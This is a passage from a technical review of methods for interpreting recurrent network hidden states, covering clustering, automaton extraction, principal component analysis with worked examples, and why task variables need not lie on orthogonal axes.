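The network trained on the simplified grammar went through this change in stages. At first, its states grouped by letter and, within each letter, by path. After 100 passes through the training strings, letters with similar predictions had moved together, but the traces of the path had almost vanished. The network's outputs after the first and second S in the grammar differed by at most 0.01, even though only the second S can end a string. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explained that the code for each letter keeps shifting early in training,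 so the network can't yet learn anything stable from the previous state. By 700 passes, the network had formed a different record of the path. The states for the second S had separated from those for the first and joined those for the second V, which also comes at the end, and the distances between states had more than doubled.

Kolen accepted that the readout constrains the clusters. He pointed out that a sufficiently flexible output function could always attach the correct node label to each cluster of a random network. But an SRN's readout takes a single weighted sum for each output, and with two or three hidden units, such a sum can't pick out an arbitrary collection of clusters. Training then has to move the clusters until the weighted sums can pick out the required ones.

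A network with more hidden units has less need to move its clusters. If m points are in general position in a space of at least m − 1 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide them into any two sets. Counting the start marker as a letter, the Reber grammar allows 18 different pairs of last letters, so a random network with 17 or more hidden units might support a correct readout without any change to its clusters. This may partly explain why the 15-unit network left the states for a single node in several places. It also suggests that good performance from a large network is weak evidence that training has reorganised the hidden states.

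A contracting network also can't retain information over long delays. Suppose a network must report whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. The histories 1000 and 11000 require different answers, however many 0s follow. In a contracting network, each 0 would bring the two states closer together, until no readout with weights of reasonable size could distinguish them. If a trained network keeps them apart indefinitely, at least part of its update is no longer a contraction. This must be true of the networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues that held three remembered signs in eight resting states. The Reber grammar doesn't require memory over long delays, so it is a poor test of whether clusters are learned.

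For these reasons, an analysis of clusters needs an untrained network of the same type and size as a baseline. The analyst runs the same sequences through it and clusters its states in the same way. Only the differences between the two results can count as effects of training. Tiňo and colleagues recommend a similar baseline for prediction scores, along with a comparison to Markov models. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues noted that larger initial weights would make the traces of the path stronger. Since training usually enlarges the weights, it would be sensible to add a baseline whose random weights are as large as the trained ones.

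### From clusters to a finite automaton

Some researchers went beyond matching clusters to nodes and tried to turn a network into explicit rules, in the form of a deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine with a finite number of states, a table giving the next state for each state and input symbol, and a list of the states in which it accepts a string. The languages such machines can recognise are called regular, and the Reber grammar defines one of them.

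Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained second-order networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s, and then extracted an automaton as follows:

1. Divide each hidden unit's range from 0 to 1 into q equal parts. With N hidden units this cuts the state space into q^N cells.
2. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state.
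3. Feed in each possible symbol and note which cell the network moves to. A cell not reached before becomes a new state of the automaton, and each move becomes an entry in its table.
4. Repeat this for the new states.
5. Merge all states of the automaton that no future input could tell apart, which leaves the smallest equivalent machine.

In practice the network reaches only a small fraction of the grid cells. The method was based on the hypothesis that training divides the state space into well-separated regions, which even a crude grid will mostly keep apart.

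In the most striking test, a program generated a random ten-state automaton that Giles and colleagues had not seen. They trained networks with six or ten hidden units on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Both ten-unit networks and one of the two six-unit networks learned the training strings. The same ten-state automaton emerged from one of the ten-unit networks with q = 2 and from the successful six-unit network with q = 2, 3 and 4. Other choices of network and q gave machines that all differed and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers guessed that the recurring ten-state automaton was the correct one, and checking it against the program's automaton confirmed the guess.

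This automaton classified every string correctly, while the networks made errors on up to about 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. The automaton is therefore a good result for anyone who wants the grammar, but a flawed account of the network, because it is right on some strings where the network is wrong. The method for choosing q also favours small machines, which is risky unless one already expects a small regular grammar.

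The grid becomes impractical as networks grow. For the 150 hidden units of Elman's word network, even q = 2 would give about 10^45 cells, though a network might reach few of them. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) makes this criticism of *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996), which demonstrated the grid on networks with eight hidden values. Clustering the visited states with k-means avoids the problem, but the 2017 paper also notes that the number of clusters can greatly affect the result, particularly if there are too few.

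### Kolen's case against extraction

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen raised more basic objections. He started from automata theory, where two histories lead to the same state only if they give the same outputs for every possible continuation. Histories that give similar outputs now may still lead to different states. In the Reber grammar, for example, nodes 1 and 3 allow the same next letters but lead to different predictions after an X. Hidden states that are close together may also represent different states, because an update may drive them apart.

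Kolen gave an example of a network with three hidden units and no input. Its output was A when the first hidden unit was negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, some points gave A and others gave B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region that the network visits. However finely an analyst divides such a state space, some cells will contain states with different futures. The extracted machine will then seem to move at random to one of several next states, although the network is deterministic.

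A contracting network may form clusters that do not result from training. If a network instead amplifies small differences, its clusters may not last long enough to serve as states. Extraction is most likely to work when a network draws states towards a limited number of regions and keeps those regions apart. A network that reliably classifies long strings from a regular language must do something close to this, but a researcher has to check by following the states over many steps.

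Kolen's other objection was that the choice of cells can determine how complex the system appears. An observer watching a dot on a spinning wheel could write r or l at regular intervals, depending on which side of a line the dot is on. The record consists of runs of r followed by runs of l, and the lengths of neighbouring runs differ by at most one. Together, the records from wheels of every speed form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because the machine would have to count each run of r to check the run of l. This language belongs to the next level of complexity, the context-free languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records from the same wheels form a language at a higher level still, the context-sensitive languages.

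The example is weaker evidence against extraction than it may seem. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three kinds of run pairs, so the complexity comes from pooling wheels of all speeds, whereas extraction deals with one network at a time. The task also fixes which strings a trained network should accept, so the analyst chooses only the internal cells. If several grids lead to the same minimal automaton, as they did for the six-unit network of Giles and colleagues, the choice of cells probably does not explain the result. Kolen's objection applies in full when each grid leads to a different large machine. He also conceded that this matters little to an engineer who only wants an automaton and will discard the network.

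### Tests against known automata

For a long time, the evidence on whether hidden states cluster by automaton state came from studies of a few small networks. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a much larger scale in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. They used 59 regular languages, most of them defined by randomly generated machines with up to 12 states. They trained SRNs, LSTMs and GRUs of several sizes on 50,000 strings per language and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. They then ran 2,000 more strings through each network and the correct automaton in parallel to label each of the roughly 10,000 hidden states with the true automaton state.

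A clustering counted as perfect if no cluster contained hidden states with different labels. The researchers gave imperfect clusterings an entropy-based ambiguity score that is 0 when every cluster is pure and 1 when every cluster is an even mixture of all the automaton's states. They also trained two linear classifiers on the labels to test whether flat boundaries could separate the automaton states.

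In 2024, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues extended the test to 600 networks trained on context-free languages in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*. A machine that recognises these languages needs a finite set of states and a stack, which is a pile of stored symbols that can grow without limit. The last column below covers only the finite states, not the stack. In both columns, n is the number of states in the known machine.

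| Method | Perfect, regular (of 1,350) | Perfect, context-free (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis (uses labels) | 1,003 | 18 |
| Logistic regression (uses labels) | 1,235 | 43 |
| k-means, n clusters | 49 | 0 |
| k-means, 6n clusters | 629 | 8 |
| k-means, 8n clusters | 783 | 10 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 1,331 | 260 |

For regular languages, k-means with one cluster per automaton state was perfect in fewer than 4% of the networks, and with eight clusters per state it was perfect in 58%. This need for extra clusters is consistent with the split nodes of the 15-unit Reber network. Muškardin and colleagues found further support when they built networks by hand with one tight cluster for each combination of state and incoming symbol, added noise to the weights and retrained them. Six clusters per state gave a perfect result in 90 of these 95 networks, and one per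 state in only 3.

The near-perfect result for mean shift, which looks for local peaks in the density of points, is much less informative. At its narrowest setting, the algorithm found up to 1,500 clusters among about 2,500 states. Many of these clusters contain only one or two states, and a cluster with one state can't be mixed. K-means with 8n clusters had a low average ambiguity of 0.018, but the ambiguity was 0.67 in the worst network. GRUs were the easiest networks to cluster, and SRNs with an unbounded squashing function were the hardest.

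The tests also bear on Kolen's claim that training does not produce the clusters. Muškardin and colleagues followed some networks during training and found that ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 depending on the type of network. Recency alone would have given these networks some clusters from the start, but the clusters matched the automaton's states more closely as the networks learned the language.

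With context-free languages, the match largely disappeared. Clustering with 8n clusters was perfect in 10 of the 600 networks, or in 16 when the researchers counted either the height of the stack or its top symbol as part of the state. Accuracy and ambiguity had a correlation of −0.80 across the regular-language networks but −0.01 across the context-free ones, so more accurate context-free networks were not easier to cluster. Muškardin and colleagues expect natural language to be harder still, but they can't test this the same way because no complete automaton for a natural language exists.

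One likely reason for the failure is that these tasks require a network to track how deeply a string is nested, or how many symbols are still unmatched. A network can keep this count by moving its hidden state a little with each symbol. The states then form a graded series rather than separate groups, and a clustering algorithm will divide the series at points that don't correspond to any distinction in the task.

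## Principal component analysis of hidden states

Principal component analysis (PCA) suits graded quantities better than clustering does, because it gives every hidden state a position along a set of new axes. These axes, the principal components, are at right angles to one another and are ordered by how much the states vary along them.

### The procedure

PCA starts from the activation matrix H, with T rows (time steps) and k columns (hidden units).

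1. Centre the matrix by subtracting each column's mean from that column. Call the result X.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / T. It has k rows and k columns, with the variances of the units on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions w that C stretches without turning: C w = λ w. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue. Give each eigenvector length 1 and sort them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. These are PC1, PC2 and so on.
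4. Project the states. A state's score on a component is the dot product of the centred state with that component.

The variance of the scores on a component equals its eigenvalue, because wᵀC w = λ wᵀw = λ.

The four-state matrix from the first section has the centred rows (−0.3, −0.4), (−0.1, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.4). Its variances are 0.05 and 0.08 and its covariance is 0.06, so the eigenvalues solve (0.05 − λ)(0.08 − λ) − 0.06² = 0. The solutions are 0.1268 and 0.0032. PC1 is (0.62, 0.79) and PC2 is (0.79, −0.62), which gives these scores:

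| Time step | PC1 | PC2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

The hidden states from many sequences form a three-dimensional array indexed by time, sequence and unit. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which flattens time and sequence into rows before centring. To draw a trajectory after PCA, the analyst joins the scores for one sequence in time order.

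### Variance explained and the number of dimensions

The variance explained by a component is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. That sum equals the total variance of the hidden units, here 0.13, so PC1 explains 97.6% and PC2 explains 2.4%. Real networks often have far fewer strong components than units. *Non-linear mechanical field reconstruction* (2026) analyses an LSTM with 64 hidden units from a model of materials under load. The first two components explain about 88% of the variance, and the first four reach 95%. The paper takes this as a sign that the hidden states lie on a low-dimensional structure related to the main variables of the material. The percentages are evidence that the structure is low-dimensional, but not that it is related to those variables.

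There are two common ways to turn the eigenvalues into a number of dimensions. One counts the components needed to reach a threshold, often 95% of the variance. The other is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

If D eigenvalues equal c and the rest are zero, the ratio is (Dc)² / (Dc²) = D. In the example it is 0.0169 / 0.0161 = 1.05, so the four states are close to one-dimensional. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) points out that one can also calculate the ratio without finding any eigenvalues. The numerator is the square of the sum of C's diagonal entries, and the denominator is the sum of the squares of all its entries.

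In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain that the participation ratio is appealing because one extra eigenvalue close to zero barely changes it, whereas the strict number of dimensions rises by one. They also cite a finding that a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance.

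The two measures can give very different results. Suppose a network has 51 hidden units, with one component of variance 50 and 50 components of variance 1. The participation ratio is 10,000 / 2,550, or about 3.9, while reaching 95% of the variance takes 46 components. The results differ because the participation ratio mostly reflects the one strong component, while reaching the threshold requires counting most of the weak ones.

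The measured participation ratio is also too low when there are few samples. When every unit is recorded, Chun and colleagues' approximation reduces to 1/measured ≈ 1/T + 1/true, where T is the number of sampled states. If the true value is 50, a sample of 100 states would give about 33, and 5,000 states would give a value close to 50. The formula assumes randomly drawn states, but successive states of a recurrent network resemble each other, so states from a few long sequences contain less information than the same number of randomly drawn states.

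### What is optimal and what is arbitrary

For a centred state x and a direction w of length 1, Pythagoras's theorem says that the squared length of x is the squared score on w plus the squared distance from x to the line along w. The average squared length over all the states is the total variance, which doesn't depend on w. The direction with the most variance therefore also gives the line closest to the states in mean squared distance. *Distributed Principal Component Analysis for Wireless Sensor Networks* states that, for any number q of components, maximising the variance they retain is equivalent to minimising the mean squared reconstruction error. Setting the derivative of that error to zero leads to C w = λ w, which is why eigenvectors appear in the procedure.

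So the first q components span the best flat q-dimensional approximation to the data, in squared error. In the example, moving each state to the nearest point on PC1 gives a mean squared error of 0.0032, which equals the eigenvalue of PC2. But this approximation may be poor for the network's output. The readout (1, −1) gives outputs of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 for the four original states, but 0.09, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.09 for their PC1 approximations. Two of the four signs are wrong, although the approximation keeps 97.6% of the variance.

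Hadid, Abdelhedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Signals to Trajectories*, a guide to PCA for brain recordings, that reversing a component's sign gives an equally good component. Left and right in a plot are therefore arbitrary. If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of the two components within their plane is also equally good, according to *Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper that carefully explains PCA. If the eigenvalues are merely close, a slightly different sample of sequences may rotate the components by a large angle.

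The principal components also depend on the scale of each unit. If unit 1 in the example had twice the activation at every step, PC1 would turn from (0.62, 0.79) to (0.85, 0.53). Many recent networks replace the squashing function with the rectifier (ReLU), which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In these networks, one can double a unit's activation by doubling the constant and all the weights that feed it, except its weight on itself. If the weights from the unit to everything else are then halved, the outputs stay the same for every input sequence, but the principal components change.

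First dividing each column by its standard deviation removes this dependence, but it also makes a nearly silent unit count as much as a very active one. Hadid and colleagues advise against rescaling automatically when differences in amplitude might be meaningful.

The components also depend on which sequences the analyst runs. If the states at t = 2 and t = 3 occurred ten times as often as the other two, PC1 would be (0.75, 0.66), even though the network is the same. Axes from two separate analyses are therefore not directly comparable. To compare singular and plural sentences, an analyst has to put the states from both into one matrix.

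### A network for relative clauses

Elman's 1990 network had learned word categories from sentences that all had much the same form. For the 1991 study, Elman wanted a task that required grammatical structure, and he generated sentences from this grammar:

```
sentence         →  noun phrase, verb phrase, "."
noun phrase      →  name  |  noun  |  noun, relative clause
verb phrase      →  verb, (noun phrase)
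relative clause  →  who, noun phrase, verb phrase
                 |  who, verb phrase, (noun phrase)
noun             →  boy, girl, cat, dog, boys, girls, cats, dogs
name             →  John, Mary
verb             →  chase, feed, see, hear, walk, live
                    (and chases, feeds, sees, hears, walks, lives)
```

Verbs had to agree in number with their subjects. *Chase* and *feed* required an object, *see* and *hear* could take one, and *walk* and *live* could not. As in the 1990 work, nothing in the input marked a word as plural or as a verb.

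Relative clauses make both rules hard to follow from word order alone. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" must agree with "dog", four words back, not the nearer "boys". "Feed" requires an object, but no noun follows it because "dog" already fills that role. A relative clause can also contain another one, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear".

The SRN had 70 hidden units. A 10-unit layer compressed each word before passing it to the hidden units, and another 10-unit layer sat between the hidden units and the output. In pilot runs, the network could not learn the task from the full mixture of sentences, so Elman trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences. No sentences in the first phase had relative clauses, but 25% did in the second, 50% in the third and 75% in the fourth. Sentences in the final phase averaged six words, and the longest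 had 16.

He tested the network on new sentences of the last kind, comparing its outputs with the true probabilities of the next word in each context. The mean cosine was 0.852, down from 0.916 on the smaller task of 1990. The standard deviation was 0.259. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a spread this wide means that some predictions were much worse than the average. Individual predictions could still be impressive. For example, after "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", rather than the noun that "chases" normally needs after it.

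### Number, verb type and depth

To find out how the network did this, Elman recorded its hidden states on the training set, calculated the 70 components, and followed a few test sentences along some of them:

| Sentences | Components | New to the network? |
|---|---|---|
| boys hear boys; boy hears boys | PC2 | No |
| boy who boys chase chases boy; boys who boys chase chase boy | PC2 | Yes |
| boy walks; boy sees boy; boy chases boy | PC1 and PC3 | The last was not; the paper does not say for the others |
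| boy chases boy | PC1 and PC11 | No |
| boy chases boy who chases boy; boy who chases boy chases boy; boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy | PC1 and PC11 | Yes |

(The paper's numbering of the new sentences in the last row is off by one letter, but these three must be the ones it means.)

PC2 marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. In the two short sentences, the paths separated at the first word and came together at the main verb. In the longer pair, the same three words, "who boys chase", come between the subject and its verb. The paths stayed apart through all three and came together at the main verb. After that verb, the subject's number doesn't affect any later word.

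Some of this would happen without training, because "boy" and "boys" have different input weights and so put any network into different states. But the input weights can't easily explain the timing. The difference on PC2 lasted for as long as the task required it and then disappeared, whereas if the update were only a contraction, the overall difference between the two states would shrink with every shared word. The same plot for an untrained network would have strengthened this argument.

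Subject nouns lay in the upper right of the plane of PC1 and PC3, with object nouns below them. The positions of the three verbs differed according to whether each verb requires, permits or excludes an object. In his 1995 chapter, Elman described verb type as a position along an axis that "cuts across" the two components, so that axis was oblique to both. PC4 separated nouns from verbs, whatever the noun's role in the sentence.

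Depth of embedding appeared on PC1 and PC11, although ten other components had more variance than PC11. When plotted on these two components, the hidden states for a simple sentence followed a characteristic path from subject to verb to object. A relative clause followed roughly the same path, shifted left and slightly down, and lay closer to whichever noun it modified. A second relative clause inside the first was shifted again. Elman saw this as a systematic code for depth that needs no separate store for each level.

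The code had limited precision and degraded after about three levels. Elman reported that this hurt predictions most when one clause interrupted another, as in "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", because the network had to use each earlier subject to predict its verb correctly. It mattered less when each clause followed the last. People also have trouble with sentences whose clauses interrupt each other, though a program with an unlimited stack would not.

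### How well the plots support the reading

Elman found the informative components by inspection, writing that the role of PC2 became apparent from examining trajectories along various dimensions. With 70 components to examine and 2,415 pairs to plot, a pattern in a handful of sentences is less surprising than it looks. For example, if a component had nothing to do with verb type and every order were equally likely, the state after "sees" would fall between the states after "walks" and "chases" a third of the time. About 23 of 70 such components would then appear to rank the verbs by their need for an object.

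Patterns that arise this way should not recur in other sentences. Elman reported that the path for relative clauses recurred in all sentences with the same grammatical form, which is good evidence against this explanation for depth of embedding. The result for number also has some support, since it held in two sentences that were new to the network and the convergence came at the right word. The result for verb type has less support. A stronger test would have fixed the components in advance and measured how well each one separates the categories in a large set of new sentences.

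Even a reliable pattern would not show that the network uses the component. The correct verb after "boy who boys chase" shows that the hidden state encoded the subject's number, because the last three words are the same in the plural version. The singular and plural states differed on PC2, but they may also have differed on other components, and the output may have depended on those. Elman did not change a state's score on PC2 to see whether the predicted verb switched from singular to plural.

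In Elman's own data, hidden states differed in a way that the task did not require. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", the network could have treated each relative clause as a repetition of the previous one without changing its predictions, but the two clauses occupied different regions on PC1 and PC11. Elman compared this to the traces of the path that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found within their clusters.

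Elman cautioned that the components "may give an incomplete picture of the actual computation", because PCA is linear but the next stage of the network may combine them nonlinearly. In his network, both the next update and the extra layer before the output apply a squashing function. The subject's number, for instance, matters to the prediction only where the main verb could come next. A difference along PC2 might therefore change the output a great deal at one point in a sentence and hardly at all at another, even though it would look the same in a plot of the scores.

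### Two recent studies

Researchers still start with plots like Elman's, but they now often follow them with interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* studies how a network with continuous states can imitate a process with discrete ones. A hidden Markov model switches at random among a few internal states, each with its own probabilities for the next output. The networks received only random noise as input and learned to produce outputs with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model.

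Without noise, the network's paths on the first two components all ran to a single point, rather than to a separate resting state for each state of the model. With noise, they circled in one direction along a closed orbit, slowing in regions that corresponded to different outputs and moving quickly between them. Models in which every state can follow every other gave several such orbits, which a second PCA within the first few components separated. The paper concludes that networks build complex switching from copies of one simple mechanism. As further evidence, it traces the switches to a small set of hidden units and confirms their role by intervening on them.

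In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) used the components themselves for their interventions. Their simulated agent moves along a track and earns a reward by stopping in a short zone near the middle. A cue marks the zone on half the trials, and on the rest the agent must work out its location by adding up its speed over time. The main network has 512 hidden units, and the PCA used 5,000 time steps. Plotted on the first two components, the hidden states formed a loop on which each point corresponded to a location on the track.

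The researchers then intervened while the network was running. At every step, they converted the hidden state into its 512 scores, set selected scores to fixed values, converted the result back into activations, and let the network continue. When they held PC1 and PC2 at values typical of places far from the reward, the agent never stopped on the track. With values typical of the reward zone or the stretch just before it, the agent stopped everywhere. Changing the leading components therefore changed the agent's behavior as expected from the plot, which shows that their link to location was more than a correlation.

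However, the agent needed more than a few components to perform well. With all the later scores set to zero, the first four could still track location, but the agent earned fewer rewards. It needed 15 components to earn more than 99% of the rewards, and more than 35 when it moved at speeds it had not encountered in training. PC6 explained only 4.1% of the variance, yet setting it to zero cut performance on trials without the cue by 93%. The activations stayed within their normal range, so the network probably did not fail because it entered wholly unfamiliar states. The result shows that the network needs something that varies along PC6, but PC6 may not correspond to a single quantity.

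Hawes and Nolan traced the need for extra components to the recurrent weights. They split the weight matrix into 512 simple parts, ordered by strength, and rebuilt the network from the strongest ones. At the training speeds, the rebuilt network needed only five parts to get more than 75% of the rewards, but at least 224 to get more than 99%. The two strongest parts maintained the estimate of location, and the many weak ones corrected errors caused by changes in speed. They concluded that a complex circuit can produce activity with few dominant dimensions.

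## Why the network's variables need not lie on orthogonal axes

A principal component, such as the PC6 that Hawes and Nolan set to zero, coincides with a task variable only under fairly special conditions. One condition is that the variables lie at right angles to one another. The right angles between principal components are not evidence of this, because PCA always produces them.

### Where the right angles come from

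The covariance matrix C is symmetric, since the covariance of unit 1 with unit 2 is the same number as the covariance of unit 2 with unit 1. Let w₁ and w₂ be two eigenvectors of C with eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂. We can calculate w₂ᵀC w₁ in two ways. Applying C to w₁ gives λ₁ w₂ᵀw₁, and applying it to w₂, which the symmetry allows, gives λ₂ w₂ᵀw₁. Therefore

(λ₁ − λ₂) w₂ᵀw₁ = 0

If the eigenvalues differ, the dot product of the eigenvectors has to be zero. If they are equal, every combination of w₁ and w₂ is also an eigenvector, and software simply returns two that are at right angles. The argument makes no assumption about the source of the data, so PCA of rainfall records or random numbers gives orthogonal axes too. (The recurrent weight matrix W is usually not symmetric, and its eigenvectors can meet at any angle.)

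### Two independent variables at 60 degrees

Suppose a network tracks two independent variables, a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Variable a moves the hidden state along a direction u, and b moves it along v. Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. The centred hidden state is then a u + b v, and its covariance matrix is C = uuᵀ + vvᵀ. Since uᵀu = vᵀv = 1 and uᵀv = cos θ,

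C(u + v) = (1 + cos θ)(u + v)

C(u − v) = (1 − cos θ)(u − v)

The principal components therefore point along the sum and the difference of the two directions. When the directions are 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, so the components explain 75% and 25% of the variance. The scores are 0.87(a + b) on PC1 and 0.5(a − b) on PC2, so each score mixes the network's two variables instead of recovering one of them.

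Let a be 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let b be 1 inside a relative clause and −1 outside. States for plural subjects inside a clause have a PC1 score of 1.73, states for singular subjects outside a clause have a score of −1.73, and all the others have a score of 0. An analyst looking at PC1 could easily conclude that the network has a special code for plural subjects in relative clauses, when it only has separate, overlapping codes for plural subjects and for relative clauses.

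When the variances are unequal, PC1 lies closer to the direction of the variable with the larger variance. If a has variance 4 and b still has variance 1, PC1 lies only 7 degrees from u. But PC2 has to be at right angles to PC1, whatever the direction of the weaker variable, so it lies 37 degrees from v. A close match between PC1 and one variable is therefore little reason to trust PC2.

### What covariance cannot tell apart

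Now take a different network, in which two variables of variance 1 lie on orthogonal axes but have a correlation of 0.5. Its covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, and the eigenvalues are again 1.5 and 0.5. If the two axes lie 45 degrees to either side of the PC1 of the 60-degree network, the two covariance matrices are identical in every entry. So is the matrix of a network whose variables really do lie along the components:

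| Angle between directions | Correlation | Variances | Does PCA find the variables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0 | 1 and 1 | No |
| 90° | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | No |
| 90° | 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

Infinitely many other combinations also fit. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the hidden states of all these networks have the same distribution, and no analysis of the unlabelled points alone can distinguish them. With other distributions, the shape of the cloud contains more information, which independent component analysis uses. An analyst with labels for a and b can also estimate u and v by regressing the hidden states on both, but must know which variables to label.

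PCA can also fail when the directions are orthogonal. If θ is 90 degrees, the variables are uncorrelated and their variances are equal, then the eigenvalues are equal and chance differences in the sample determine the axes. For example, with sample variances of 1.02 and 0.98 and a covariance of 0.02, PC1 lies 22.5 degrees from u. PCA reliably finds the axes of two variables only if the variables are orthogonal, uncorrelated and clearly different in variance.

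### The plane and the axes within it

PCA is much better at finding the plane that contains the two directions than at finding the directions themselves. If a 70-unit network's centred states all have the form a u + b v, then 68 eigenvalues are zero, and the other two eigenvectors span exactly the plane of u and v, whatever the angle between them. Adding independent noise of equal variance to every unit raises all the eigenvalues by the same amount and leaves the plane unchanged, but noise of unequal variance can tilt it.

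Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Lambiotte and Goriely (2026), in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks*, built networks in which the plane and its axes are both known. One has 64 units and carries the two variables of a van der Pol oscillator, a standard system that settles into a repeating cycle. Its internal state is Γy + b, where y holds the two variables and the columns of Γ are the directions along which they move the state. These columns must be linearly independent but need not be orthogonal. If Γ is known, its pseudo-inverse can be used to recover y exactly. PCA on the internal states could find the plane but not, in general, the columns.

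The pseudo-inverse also shows that an oblique variable has two directions, one along which it moves the state and one for reading its value. In the 60-degree example, let u be (1, 0) and v be (0.5, 0.87). To read a without picking up b, one has to take the dot product of the state with (1, −0.58), which is at right angles to v and 30 degrees from u. The reading directions for a and b meet at 120 degrees, although the variables move the state along directions that meet at 60. The two kinds of direction coincide only for orthogonal variables.

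In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), Yao, Li and Liu object to analyses that treat these directions as interchangeable, for instance by adding a linear classifier's weight vector to the state. Analysts can make the same mistake with PCA, because they both read scores along a component and move the state along it. In the 60-degree example, moving the state along PC1 changes a and b by equal amounts.

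Verb type is an early example of a variable that didn't line up with a single component. In Elman's network, its axis cut across PC1 and PC3, so a score on either component alone would describe it only partly. Elman claimed only that the components give "a somewhat more localized description" of the hidden states than single units do.

Elman's plot shows that verb type was not a principal component, but not that it was oblique to the network's other variables. Variables on orthogonal axes could give the same result if they were correlated or had nearly equal variances. To find out, one would have to estimate the directions for verb type and another variable, such as a noun's role in the sentence, and measure the angle between them in all 70 dimensions.

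### Angles depend on the coordinates

We may learn little about what a network computes even from a measured angle between two variables' axes. A linear recurrent network, which has no squashing function, updates its state by h(t) = W h(t−1) + U x(t) and outputs V h(t). For any invertible matrix A, a second network with the matrices AWA⁻¹, AU and VA⁻¹ gives the same outputs for every input sequence if it starts from A times the first network's initial state. Its state is then always A h(t), so the angles between the variables' axes can differ between the two networks.

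The angles between the variables can differ, however. If A has the rows (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15), it maps the directions u and v, which are 60 degrees apart, to (1, 0) and (0, 1). PCA on the new network would find two components that each explain 50% of the variance, instead of 75% and 25%. Other choices of A would put the variables 5 degrees apart. Whether two variables are orthogonal therefore depends on which equivalent network training produces. Training may still make some of these networks more likely, for example through noise or a penalty on large weights.

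Yao and colleagues argue more generally that if one can change a quantity by rewriting a network without changing what it computes, the quantity belongs to that set of weights rather than to the function. They note that the number of dimensions the states occupy, and the flat region they span, survive any invertible map. Angles, the participation ratio and the subspace of the leading components survive only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling. So the full plane in the two-variable example survives any invertible map, but the best two-dimensional summary of states that fill 70 dimensions may not. They accept that the geometry of one trained network is still a legitimate subject, but say that a researcher who wants to generalise has to show that the geometry recurs across training runs.

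Networks with tanh units can be rewritten in far fewer coordinate systems than linear ones. The change of coordinates A must give the same result whether it is applied before or after the squashing function, so A tanh(z) must equal tanh(Az) for every signal z. The entries of tanh(Az) never exceed 1 in size, so a row of A can't add together two units that may both be close to 1. This leaves only reordering the units and flipping their signs, which changes no angles. Logistic units, like those in Elman's networks, are similar, except that flipping a unit means replacing its activation with one minus that activation. Angles in such networks are therefore less arbitrary than in linear ones, but tanh is almost linear for small signals, so a network that stays in that range has nearly as much freedom as a linear one.

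ReLU networks lie in between, because one can rescale each unit separately. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but doubling the first unit turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which meet at 53 degrees.

### The causal inner product

The vectors at a language model's output can be transformed linearly without changing its predictions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes the last step of such a model. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, has a vector γ for each word, and gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ). Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it can't determine the angles between the vectors.

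Park and colleagues propose setting the angles between concept directions according to what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Their causal inner product replaces the dot product of γ and γ′ with γᵀMγ′, where the matrix M makes the directions of every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

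Finding M this way would require a great many known concepts, so they also assume that the values of a randomly drawn vocabulary word on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This still leaves one free number per dimension. The simplest choice of these numbers makes M the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using this M is equivalent to whitening the vectors (rescaling them to have the same variance in every direction) and then taking ordinary dot products.

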